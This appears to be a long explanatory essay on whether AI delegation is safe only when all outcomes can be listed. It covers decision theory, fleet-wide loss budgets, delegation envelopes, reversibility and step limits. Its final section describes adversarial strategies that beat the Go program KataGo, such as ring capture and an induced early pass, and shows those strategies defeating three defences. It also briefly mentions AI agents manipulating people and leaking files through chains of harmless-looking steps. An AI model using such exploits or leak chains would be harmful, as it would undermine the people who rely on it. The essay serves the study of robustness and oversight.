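# Should AI be trusted only with decisions whose possible outcomes can all be listed?

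## What the rule says and what "closed" means

Delegating a decision to an AI system means letting it choose and carry out an action without a person approving that action first. When a chess program chooses a move this way, the rules determine which moves it can make, and the game can end only in a win, a loss or a draw. When an AI system answers a company's email, there are no comparable rules that define the possible replies and outcomes. The reply might settle a complaint, promise a refund the company never offered, or disclose another customer's address, and whoever set up the system cannot be confident that they have thought of everything else that might happen.

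Under one simple rule, delegation is safe if someone can list every possible outcome in advance and unsafe otherwise. "Safe" here means that the people who bear the consequences have good reason to accept the risk of not checking each action. The rule has no single author. Its parts come from decision theory (the formal study of choice under uncertainty), safety engineering, and recent work on AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps by using software tools.

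In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, while Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI advocated human control. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected that account of his views and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a particular task. The remaining disagreement was over where to draw the line between the two.

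### Sufficient or necessary

A complete list of outcomes is one candidate for that boundary. An outcome here is any result of an action that matters to someone, whether or not it belongs to the task. A set of outcomes is closed when it includes every outcome that could occur. The claim of sufficiency is that a person may delegate a decision to AI if its set of outcomes is closed. The claim of necessity is that a person should not delegate in an open domain, where unlisted outcomes can occur. Anyone who would trust AI "only" with listable decisions is asserting necessity, and may or may not believe in sufficiency as well.

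A single closed domain in which delegation does serious harm would refute sufficiency, and a single open domain in which delegation is safe would refute necessity. People who wrongly relied on sufficiency would discover the mistake through the harm. Wrongly relying on necessity is harder to notice because the loss consists of missed benefits, but that loss could be large. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quoted Amodei on driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from end to end, where he thought giving AI more agency was clearly desirable in many cases. None of these tasks has an obvious list of possible outcomes, so a strict reading of necessity would rule out delegating any of them. People who favour delegating such work appeal to a track record. Mills gave their argument about cars, which is that once statistics show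 driverless cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all.

### Actions, outcomes and tests of success

People who call a task closed may be referring to the actions the system can take, the outcomes that can follow, or the way to tell success from failure. A task can easily be closed in one of these senses but not in another.

The action set is everything the system is able to do, including things nobody meant it to do. Suppose the company no longer lets its email system write freely, and software restricts it to five approved letters. The system then has six options for each incoming message, including sending no reply. The outcomes are still open. A letter that offers a refund within ten days may calm one customer and give another an idea for a fraud, and if the system sends it to enough people, the refunds may empty the company's account.

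A test of success is closed when there is a specification (a formal statement of what counts as success) and a checker (a procedure that decides whether a result meets it). The company might count a reply as successful if the customer does not write again within a week. A short program could apply that test to every case and always give a clear verdict, but it would also pass a reply that frightened a customer into silence. Outcomes can also be closed while actions stay open, though the examples are odd. For instance, a system could write any text about whether a lamp in an empty room should be on, and software could delete everything except a final yes or no before anyone reads it. The system could write endlessly many texts, but the only possible outcomes are that the lamp is on or off.

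The rule concerns outcomes. Limiting the actions an AI can take does not by itself provide a complete list of possible outcomes, though it may help for other reasons. Formal models of delegation are attempts to state those reasons exactly.

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, kept the same matters apart. Simon, one of the founders of AI research, named six marks of a well-structured problem. One is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, with a mechanical way of applying it. Another is a representation of the legal moves, along with any illegal ones the solver might consider. A further mark applies when solving the problem means acting on the external world: the solver's model must then reflect the effects of each action with complete accuracy. (The rest require that the solver can represent every state of the problem and everything it might learn,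 and that the computation and search stay within practical limits.)

Simon's contrary example is an architect designing a house from scratch. The architect starts with no definite criterion of success and could build with anything from field stone to ice. The finished building also differs from the plans. Simon noted that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, presumably not by design, and that nobody predicted how New York's air would affect the colour of the Seagram Building. Choosing a single chess move can be a well-structured problem, but playing a whole game is not, because a move on a real board is irrevocable and often has consequences the player did not foresee.

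Simon denied that any real boundary separates well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. He held that the world presents ill-structured problems, which become well structured when somebody formalises them for a solver. He was arguing that existing AI methods could work on both kinds, which doesn't settle whether a machine should be left alone with them. But if a problem is closed because of how somebody formalised it, anyone who relies on its being closed needs to know who formalised it and what they left out.

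### Finite, enumerable and bounded

Closure is also easy to confuse with being finite or enumerable. A set is finite if counting its members comes to an end. It is enumerable if a definite procedure lists its members one by one, so that each eventually appears. The whole numbers are enumerable because counting 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on reaches every one of them, but they have no upper limit. If a mistake could cost any whole number of dollars, a person could enumerate the possible losses and still have no idea how large the loss might be.

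By contrast, the numbers between 0 and 1 all lie within known limits, but no procedure can list them. Given any list of decimals between 0 and 1, one can write a new decimal that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on. (Using only the digits 4 and 5 avoids numbers that can be written in two ways, such as 0.5 and 0.4999….) The new number is also between 0 and 1 but appears nowhere on the list. Similarly, nobody can list the positions of a valve that can stand anywhere between shut and fully open, but an engineer may know the worst that any position could do. The loss is then bounded, meaning there is a known limit on how bad an outcome can be.

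A very short list of outcomes can include a disaster. An AI system that decides whether to open a floodgate tonight may face two outcomes that matter, a dry town and a flooded one. If someone can put a figure on the harm from each, the larger figure is formally an upper bound, but no resident would accept it. Taken literally, the rule fails here, because being able to list every outcome is not enough to justify trusting the system unless the operators know that it will not err. A defender of the rule has to add that the worst outcome on the list must be tolerable.

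Neither a list of outcomes nor a limit on them gives their probabilities. The economist Knight (1921) argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* that a business can treat its losses as an ordinary cost without foreseeing each result, provided it knows all the possible outcomes and the probability of each. A champagne maker, for example, loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting, so it includes the loss in the price, as it does the cost of labour. Knight used "risk" for measurable cases like this and "uncertainty" for those that nobody can measure. Calculation gives the odds for a perfect die, and tables of past losses give them for fires in buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can use neither method, because too few other decisions are similar enough to form a group.

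Knight's distinction is independent of the one between closed and open domains. The manufacturer can list every outcome as "profit, loss or break even" and still have no odds for them. A fire insurer has usable odds without a list of every way a building can catch fire. The insurer is in much the same position as people who would trust driverless cars on their record, and the success of insurance counts against the claim that a complete list is necessary, at least where there are many similar cases and no single loss is ruinous. Knight thought a sensible person would hardly ever treat a decision as wholly isolated, unless it staked a whole fortune or a life. After such a loss, there are no later cases to balance it. He also allowed for events so revolutionary and unexpected that they hardly count as errors of judgement. Such events make a domain open, and they do not appear in a table of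 past losses.

### Who closes the list

The statistician Leonard Savage built a theory of rational choice on complete lists, though he acknowledged that people seldom have one. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) begins with a "world", the object a person is uncertain about. A state of the world is a description that leaves out nothing relevant, and an act attaches a consequence to every state. In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Three acts and two states give six consequences, from a six-egg omelette to five good eggs ruined. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelette, Savage splits each state in two, according to whether it would, which makes four states. This method handles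 any doubt the cook has thought of, but not outcomes nobody has thought of.

Taken to its limit, the method would require a person to compare every possible policy for the rest of life, against every possible state of the world, and choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", because the task is so far beyond human power. He thought planning a picnic or playing chess on the same principle was equally impossible. The rules of chess determine every possible game, so a complete list can exist in principle even if nobody can write it out or search it.

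People therefore apply the method to what Savage called small worlds, which are simplified versions of the large one. A small world ignores some distinctions, but it can still have infinitely many states, and Savage's postulates in fact require that. For someone who cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" is a complete description, although it covers 2,048 different conditions of the other eleven. A list is easy to complete if its entries are coarse. "The customer is satisfied" and "the customer is not satisfied" cover every possible outcome of an email, as would any list that ended with "anything else". But a customer who shrugs and one who sues would then fall under the same entry, so the rule needs a list whose entries separate everything that matters.

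Savage could not give a general criterion for choosing a small world and thought it was a matter of judgement and experience. According to Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), modern Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probability, act as if Savage's theory were the rational way to choose in every circumstance.

There is a further difficulty inside the small world itself. A man named Jones, in another of Savage's examples, chooses between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. These look like three sure results. But the worth of the convertible depends on whether Jones gets his holiday somewhere warm, and the worth of the money on illness and inflation. What the small world treats as a final consequence is, in the large world, another gamble. Savage worked out what this can do to the odds. Let *h* and *g* be two prizes, with *h* the better, let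 *B* be an event, and let *P* be the person's probability in the large world. The probability *Q* that fits the person's choices in the small world is then

*Q*(*B*) = *P*(*B*) × E(*h* − *g* | *B*) / E(*h* − *g*),

where E is the average value and the bar means "given that *B* happens". Take a simplified case. Jones thinks a dry summer as likely as a wet one, and the convertible is worth 3 units more than nothing in a dry summer and 1 unit more in a wet one. The average advantage is 2, so *Q*(dry) = ½ × 3/2 = ¾. His choices among bets on the weather with the car as the prize would be perfectly consistent, and they would imply odds he does not believe. The two probabilities agree when the event has no bearing on what the prizes are worth, as with the numbers in an ordinary lottery. Savage judged the danger of being misled remote, but he had no workable test for it and called that "ground for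 caution".

Computer scientists met the same problem when designing databases. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) gave the name "closed-world assumption" to the common practice of treating a statement as false if it cannot be proved from the database. For example, if an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a clerk concludes that the flight does not go there. Under an open-world assumption, the clerk could conclude nothing from the missing entry, so the airline would also have to record every connection it does not fly.

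The habit saves a great deal of space, but Reiter made clear that it presumes total knowledge of the domain. Where there are gaps, it can produce a contradiction. Suppose a database records only that at least one of two flights is late. Nobody can prove from this that either particular flight is late, so the assumption treats both as on time, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent Horn database, a type that cannot contain such either-or entries.

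*Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, a later abstract (Reiter, 1981), separates out another assumption, domain closure, under which the individuals in the database are all the individuals there are. The email system's designers might make similar assumptions. If they kept a register of known harms, they might use the closed-world assumption to conclude that this reply leaks no private data because no entry connects it with a leak. They might also assume that the register lists every kind of harm, which is closer to domain closure and is what the rule requires of a list of outcomes. An airline can make such assumptions about its own timetable because it decides which flights to run, and the rules of chess similarly settle what counts as a win. The email system's designers have no comparable authority over what customers, courts and thieves will do with a reply.

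## Why a closed list should make delegation safer

Sometimes a person has the authority to complete a list of outcomes, and can then argue for delegation without knowing anything about the AI system's motives. Suppose a company lets an AI agent move its employees' flights when a meeting changes, and its payment software rejects any new ticket that costs over $200 more than the old one. Suppose also that only three results matter. The agent may book a suitable flight at no extra cost, book a suitable flight and waste up to $200, or book nothing, in which case an assistant spends $20 worth of time on the job.

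1. Whatever the agent does, the result will be one of the three on the list.
2. The company knows the most that each result can cost.
3. The largest of these costs is $200.
4. So no rebooking can cost the company more than $200, whatever the agent believes or wants.
5. If the company can bear a loss of $200, it can let the agent book without approving the ticket first.

If *O* is the set of outcomes and *c*(*o*) is the cost of outcome *o*, the worst case is *W* = max *c*(*o*) over all *o* in *O*. The formula doesn't depend on how the agent chooses, so the limit holds even if the agent is badly informed or hostile. The company doesn't need any probabilities either, so the argument also covers the cases that Knight called uncertain. People reason the same way when they lend a stranger an amount they can afford to lose.

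This depends on the payment software. If the agent could raise the limit itself or pay another way, step 1 would be false.

Even if the company can bear the worst case, delegation may not be worthwhile. If a good rebooking saves $20 of an assistant's time and a bad one wastes $200, the company gains on average only if the agent gets more than ten in every eleven right. So the company still needs some evidence about the agent. The list makes that evidence safer to gather, because the company knows how much each trial could cost. Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025) analyzes a related trade-off between worst-case and best-case payoffs for a designer who does not know whether an AI is aligned.

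### Trusting an agent with one kind of decision or with every kind

How much a person needs to know about an agent also depends on how many kinds of decision they hand over. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the person delegating, called the principal, is unsure about the agent's accuracy (how good its beliefs are), values (how closely its aims match the principal's) and reach (the actions and problems open to it).

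They began with an agent that shares the principal's values and differs only in its beliefs. The principal should be willing to hand over every possible decision if, in each one, she expects the agent's choice to do at least as well as any option she could pick herself. Dorst and colleagues had proved in 2021 that this is so exactly when she "totally trusts" the agent, which means that

E[*X* | E*ₐ*(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*

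for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*. Here E is the principal's expectation and E*ₐ* is the agent's. If she learns that the agent expects a new flight to save at least two hours, she must come to expect a saving of at least two hours as well. The same must go for share prices, tumours and anything else a decision might turn on.

An agent can deserve total trust without being perfect. In one example, the world is in state *a* or state *b*, and the principal thinks them equally likely. The agent will give *a* a probability of 0.8 if *a* is the true state, and *b* a probability of 0.9 if *b* is. If the principal must bet one unit on a state at even odds, she expects to gain nothing by guessing and one unit by delegating, because the agent would always bet on the true state. To delegate everything, though, she would need this kind of confidence in the agent on every question, and Herrmann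 and colleagues thought people rarely have it.

The condition is stricter still if the agent's values may differ from the principal's. Herrmann and colleagues proved that the principal should then hand over every decision only if learning the agent's beliefs and values would bring her own preferences into line with the agent's. If she would prefer action *a* to action *b* once she knew them, the agent must prefer *a* to *b* too. And whenever the agent thinks one event more likely than another, she must come to think it at least as likely as the other.

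The proof shows that a single disagreement is enough to break this condition. Suppose the agent prefers *b* when it has a certain set of beliefs and values, but the principal would prefer *a* if she knew the agent had them. One can then construct a choice between two options. If the agent has those beliefs and values, the first option leads to *a* and the second to *b*. If it does not, both lead to the same result. An agent with those beliefs and values picks the second option, so the principal would do better by choosing for herself. The construction works only if people can combine actions in this way. The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, that it might break a tie either way, and that the principal strictly prefers one guaranteed result to another.

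With a smaller set of decisions, the principal can delegate despite such disagreements. In another example, she thinks the chance of rain is 0.5. Someone will offer her a bet at a price *x* she does not yet know. She gains 1 − *x* if it rains and loses *x* if it stays dry. The agent wants what she wants, and its probability of rain will be either 0.6 or 0.4. She thinks it is far too cautious, so she would be certain of rain if she learned that its probability was 0.6, and certain of a dry day if she learned that it was 0.4. The agent accepts the bet when the price is below its own probability. The principal's expected gains at four possible prices are as follows.

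| Price of the bet | Expected gain if she decides | Expected gain if she delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Delegating is never worse for her than deciding herself, and it is better at prices between 0.4 and 0.6, where the agent's two forecasts lead to different decisions. She and the agent still disagree about some bets. At a price of 0.9, an agent whose probability is 0.6 expects to lose 0.3 and declines. If the principal knew its forecast, she would feel sure of gaining 0.1 and accept. But if she didn't delegate, she would have to decide without knowing the forecast and would also decline, so the disagreement doesn't make her worse off.

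The method used in the proof produces a decision that she should keep for herself, even though she can safely hand over all the ordinary bets on rain. Suppose someone offers her a bet at 0.9 that counts only if the agent's probability turns out to be 0.6. She thinks there is an even chance that it will count, in which case she gains 0.1, so she expects to gain 0.05 by accepting. The agent would turn the bet down for the same reason as before.

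These results support delegating one kind of decision at a time, but they give less support to closed lists. The model has finitely many states, and every option has a definite payoff in each, so every decision in it is closed, including those that make delegating everything so demanding. Narrowing the range of decisions relaxes the demand for shared values, but listing the outcomes does not by itself narrow that range.

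Knowing the worst case also doesn't settle who should decide. Herrmann and colleagues imagined a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 units with equal probability. Alice may open it and take what is inside, or leave it and get nothing. If she decides, she always opens it and averages 2 units. Bob knows more, because he can rule out one of the wrong values before deciding. But his own payoff from opening is either 4 units more than Alice's or 3 units less, with equal probability, and he acts in his own interest. Across the twelve equally likely cases, Alice would average about 1.92 units with Bob in charge, so she should decide for herself, even though the list of outcomes is complete and the worst is −5 whoever decides.

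Whether to delegate can also depend on reach, the range of options an agent has. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob has access to those and two better ones. If each is equally likely to face any box within reach, Alice averages about 0.67 units and Bob 1.9, so she should let Bob act for her. Herrmann and colleagues added that greater reach can also make things much worse. An AI system may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated ways of manipulating others. Confining a system to a closed list limits its reach, giving up unlisted benefits to exclude unlisted harms.

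### Small losses that add up

The company's $200 limit applies to a single rebooking. If the agent makes 10,000 rebookings and wastes $200 each time, the company loses $2 million. In general, the worst case for *N* actions that can each cost up to *W* is *N* × *W*, provided that the costs add. The company therefore needs a limit on the number of actions or on the running total, as well as on each action. Without one, it has no worst case for the year, even if it can list every possible result of each rebooking.

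Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated this problem with a fleet of fifty purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and their owner would tolerate a total of $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. An alert about rising prices then gave every agent a reason to buy at once. Each order passed its own check, but the fleet broke the overall limit in all 300 runs, with losses averaging 2.4 times the limit. With the limit unchanged, a fleet of ten agents stayed within it, while a fleet of a thousand lost 48 times that amount.

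Agents that share an underlying model are especially likely to make mistakes together, because an update by the supplier could change the behaviour of all of them at once. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) gives this as a reason to monitor the total across agents, and proposes a rolling ceiling on that total as well as a ceiling on each action.

Small automated actions added up to a disaster well before the current generation of AI. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that the firm traded more than 397 million shares and eventually lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and did not act on them that day.

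Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's remedy is a shared budget. Before an order goes through, software that the agents cannot alter estimates how much of the money would be lost for good. It charges the budget a cautious 52 per cent of the order's value, which the actual loss should exceed only one time in twenty, and refuses any order that would take the total charges over the limit. In the simulation, no run with correct charges broke the limit, even with a thousand agents. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces, the separate checks let all of it through, whereas the budget let through $459,000.

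The budget provided this safety but allowed only 14 per cent of the purchases that the alert prompted. A simpler mechanism, which stopped the fleet once losses reached the limit, blocked fewer purchases in advance but acted too late if the losses were reported after a delay. The budget also depends on correct estimates. If someone misclassifies a type of order, or if losses assumed to be independent occur together, the true total can exceed the limit while the recorded total stays below it. Step 2 of the worst-case argument, that the principal knows the costs, is therefore as important as the list itself.

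### Permission to act in an open world

Most office work does not come with a complete list of possible outcomes. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, tried to define which parts of such work an organisation could still delegate. They distinguished closed-world solvers, which work on tasks whose legal moves, admissible evidence and criteria of success are all settled in advance, from open-world agents, which start work with some of these unsettled. Thinking for longer helps a closed-world solver, but it may only help an open-world agent refine its answer to the wrong question.

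They divided what remains unsettled into four gaps: what exactly someone is asking for (semantic), which sources the agent may rely on (evidentiary), which method it should use (procedural), and who has the authority to act (institutional). The size of each gap is the probability that the organisation has not specified that matter well enough for the action in question. If asked to "rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting", the agent might not know the new arrival deadline, might have an outdated travel policy, might have no way to release a seat it has reserved, or might need a manager's approval.

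An organisation can deal with each gap in advance by writing rules. The actions that satisfy all four sets of rules form what Armesto and Kolb called a delegation envelope:

*D* = { *a* ∈ *A* : σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*) }.

Here *A* is the set of available actions, and ∧ means "and". The four conditions are that action *a* fits the request (σ), rests on admissible evidence (ε), follows a permitted method (π) and falls within the agent's authority (ι). The agent may act alone inside the envelope. At the edge it must ask a person, which assumes it can tell where the edge is. Outside the envelope it must refer the matter upwards or do nothing. In the travel example, the agent may act alone on a domestic trip in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200, but it only reserves the seat and drafts a message to the traveller.

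Often nobody can be certain that an action meets all four conditions, so a second version of the envelope allows an action if the probability that it meets them all is at least α(*R*), where *R* is the action's severity and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. An organisation might accept a fairly low probability for reformatting a document and require a much higher one for a medical recommendation. Even if an action has a 97 per cent chance of meeting each condition, it has only an 89 per cent chance of meeting all four, assuming the chances are independent.

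Armesto and Kolb also addressed sequences of actions. They argued that steps which are permitted one by one can add up to something forbidden. An organisation may allow an employee to draft a payment instruction and also to approve payments, but forbid the same person from doing both for one payment, since that would make fraud easy. They therefore required a sequence to pass a further test, *G*, that looks at all the steps together:

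*D*\* = { (*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ) : every *a*ⱼ is in its envelope *D*ⱼ, and *G*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ) holds }.

Test *G* covers the order of the steps, the separation of duties and cumulative risk, so it could include a limit on the total cost of 10,000 rebookings. It is also much harder to write than a rule for one step, because with the email system's six options per message, even ten messages allow more than 60 million sequences.

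The envelope is a set of permitted actions, so it does not identify the worst possible outcome. An agent could follow every rule when reserving a seat, and the traveller could still miss the meeting that the trip was for. Armesto and Kolb acknowledged that an organisation with harmful policies could authorise harmful actions. Their article presents a conceptual framework and proposes tests of whether clearer rules help more than extra computation, but they ran no experiments. Both are executives at Taller Technologies, a software company whose products they used as illustrations. Their framework does offer a way to delegate part of an open task. A security agent, for example, might have permission to disconnect an infected computer but not to delete anything on it.

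### Bounds without a list

Mateusz's post *Bounded AI might be viable*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, instead proposes limiting what AI systems are capable of and how far their effects can spread. A "Bounded AI" could have large effects only within a chosen domain, and even there it would have to obey constraints that prevent serious damage. People would also need to be able to interrupt it. Its developers would describe how far its effects could spread and how easily people could stop them, both inside and outside the domain. The system would qualify if that description were enough to infer that using it would not cause unacceptable damage.

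Mateusz applied this to an AI system that guides a surgical robot. The system would test its actions on a digital model of the patient's body before performing them, and would defer to a human surgeon when both the uncertainty and the possible harm were great. It would need to be good at planning operations, but its developers would keep it from understanding the digital model well enough to manipulate it, and would probably withhold knowledge that has no use in surgery.

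This approach requires that losses be bounded, but not that every outcome be listed. It depends on the hope that there is a "Goldilocks Zone", in which systems are capable enough to deliver the main benefits of superintelligence but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Mateusz conjectured that this zone exists. Part of the evidence was that the models of early 2025 had very uneven abilities. OpenAI's o1, for instance, could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses optimally. Mateusz did not know how long such unevenness would last, and it is weak evidence about later, more general systems.

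Bounded AI also shares a problem with closed lists, since people must know the domain well to set the limits. For this reason, Mateusz ruled out fully automating AI safety research, though not the parts that people could reliably oversee. In many other fields, including driving and medical research, beneficial abilities are hard to separate from potentially harmful ones. People then have to make up for uncertain bounds by interrupting the AI, which works only if they notice the effects before they become unacceptable. An email that reveals a customer's address may do harm before anyone can react.

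### Checking results and undoing them

People can also check a result before they use it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind suggested "contract-first decomposition", under which a delegator hands over a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, complex or expensive to check, the delegator keeps dividing the task until the pieces suit the available checks, such as formal proofs or automatic software tests. They allowed "trustless" delegation for such tasks, meaning that the delegator relies on the check rather than the character of whoever did the work. Open-ended research would still require a trusted agent or costly supervision, and designing an attractive logo would require human judgement along the way.

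A closed test of success can thus replace a closed list of outcomes. A system may produce any of infinitely many answers, as long as a checker rejects the bad ones before they take effect. But the specification and the way the delegator divides the task must both account for everything that matters. In Armesto and Kolb's payment example, the draft and the approval could each pass their own check but break the rules in combination. Besides verifiability, Tomašev and colleagues wanted stricter control over tasks that are critical or hard to reverse.

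Reversibility can deal with outcomes that nobody listed, because if a company can restore everything to its earlier state, it does not need to have foreseen what went wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on automated software security, ranks reversibility as the most important of five criteria for automating an action because it "converts an error into a cost". The others are the severity of the possible harm, the time available for review, the existence of an independent check, and exposure to attackers. Official guidance in Singapore also combines several criteria. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) tells organisations to consider the range of an agent's actions, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy, and to require human approval at checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions.

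It can be hard to tell whether an action is reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions available to AI agents into five classes, from R0 for actions that only read information to R4 for those that operators should treat as irreversible. Under its criteria, exact restoration is possible only if someone has a full record of the earlier state, the agent or person responsible already has the power to restore it without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Sending information to an outsider therefore belongs in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

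In their experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file after an agent edited it brought back the original text but also erased changes that someone else had made since. Whether an action was reversible could also depend on what the agent had done before. Reading a private file changes nothing and requesting a web page may seem harmless, but an agent that does both could leak the file's contents. Waghmare and Sufi tested a safeguard against such leaks on recordings of earlier agent runs. In the 29 runs where they could identify the action behind a successful attack, the safeguard would have required approval for that action every time. A simpler rule that required approval only for changes would have done so in 18. The safeguard covered the other 11 because it treated web requests as possible leaks.

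The safeguard would also have requested approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, an average of about 1.6 requests per run. Waghmare and Sufi did not offer reversibility as a substitute for limits on severity or authority, because even an action that can be compensated for later may do serious harm first. For example, if an agent cancels the wrong flight, the airline may refund the fare, but the traveller could still miss a meeting.

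### Limiting the number of steps

Another proposal limits how long an agent can act before a person intervenes. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025), a researcher at IBM, considered risks as extreme as human extinction and argued that nobody can list all the possible causes of such a catastrophe, or observe enough of the world to know when one is near. But developers know which actions they have made available to an agent, and the agent can count the ones it takes. Developers can exclude actions that are dangerous by themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon, so the remaining danger lies in long combinations of apparently harmless steps.

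In its simplest form, the rule allows an agent to take *T* steps in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to *T* − 1 steps carry very low risk. A developer would tell the regulator which actions the agent may take, how many it may take without human involvement, and why shorter sequences appear to be safe. Osogami compared this to existing rules based on how much computation is used to train a model, which rest on the assumption that a slightly larger model is only slightly more dangerous. Requiring new evidence at every stage would slow the growth of AI autonomy, as Osogami intended.

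The proposal needs evidence about a very large number of sequences, though it does not need a list of outcomes. Developers cannot try all 60 million ways to answer ten emails, so they would have to generalise from a sample, which can easily miss a rare disaster. Each extension also assumes that one more step adds little risk, which would be false if, say, the last step in a long series completed a fraudulent payment.

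The result also depends on what counts as an action and when the count starts again. Osogami suggested counting only actions with tangible effects on the world, and treating the combined actions of cooperating agents as a single structure with a limit on its size. Osogami had no solution for agents that happen to work together without communicating, as the purchasing agents did when they all responded to the same alert. If the flight-booking agent's count starts again with each traveller, the agent could stay within ten steps on every trip and still waste $2 million over 10,000 trips.

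## Board games: Go, chess and Diplomacy

Go is the strongest case for the rule. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board with 361 points, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Every point is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3³⁶¹ arrangements of stones, or about 10¹⁷². Only a little over 1 per cent of these are legal positions, but that still leaves roughly 2 × 10¹⁷⁰, far too many to write out. A game can end only in a win for Black, a win for White or, under some rules, a draw, so a person can list every outcome without knowing anything about the positions in between.

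Go programs have also been stronger than any human player for years. If being able to list every possible outcome were enough to make an AI system reliable, these programs should be reliable.

### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program, and learned mainly by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches ahead from the most promising moves. Researchers call each step of this search a visit. KataGo plays better when it has more visits for each move.

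In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents, called adversaries, specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. An adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but it had practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict KataGo's replies.

Their first adversary played KataGo with its search turned off and tricked it into passing too early. The adversary then passed too, ending the game while it was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of the time, although it was trained with only 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained another adversary against the protected version. This one won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger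 than the best human players. Even at ten million visits per move, KataGo lost 72 per cent of games.

The adversary wins with a simple strategy. It builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround the group with a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' own summary, reports that KataGo misses many chances to save the ring and still rates its position as winning long after the game is lost. The same strategy works against several other superhuman programs, and human experts can learn to use it without a computer's help. Yet the adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs.

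KataGo's excellent record against other opponents did not reveal this. A track record reliably predicts future results only if future cases resemble past ones, and an opponent who is looking for weaknesses can make sure they don't. People who use KataGo to practise at home can still rely on its ordinary record, because they aren't searching for its mistakes.

### Three attempts at a defence

Such a weakness seemed easier to repair in Go than in many other settings, because the program is far better than any human, its opponent has a limited number of legal moves, and people who understand the trick can easily teach a novice to avoid it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

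KataGo's developer had already begun using one of them in December 2022, by starting a small fraction of the program's practice games from hand-written positions that contained the dangerous rings. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary every time. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against two later versions of the program, from December 2023 and May 2024.

For another defence, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. By the end, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacks it had trained against.

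They also replaced the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program using a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. At 512 visits, this program lost 2.5 per cent of its games against the original adversary, which had never played it before.

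New adversaries defeated all three defences.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move for the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | Trick involving a gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | Variant of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024) | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Long ring with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
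| Nine-round arms race | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. It then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network received a list of the moves the rule made illegal. It therefore made this mistake despite having a complete and correct statement of the rules.

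The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that training a program against any one fixed attack took little computation, so they thought that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. However, in their arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. The programs also seemed to have to learn each variation separately, whereas people recognise a ring whatever its shape.

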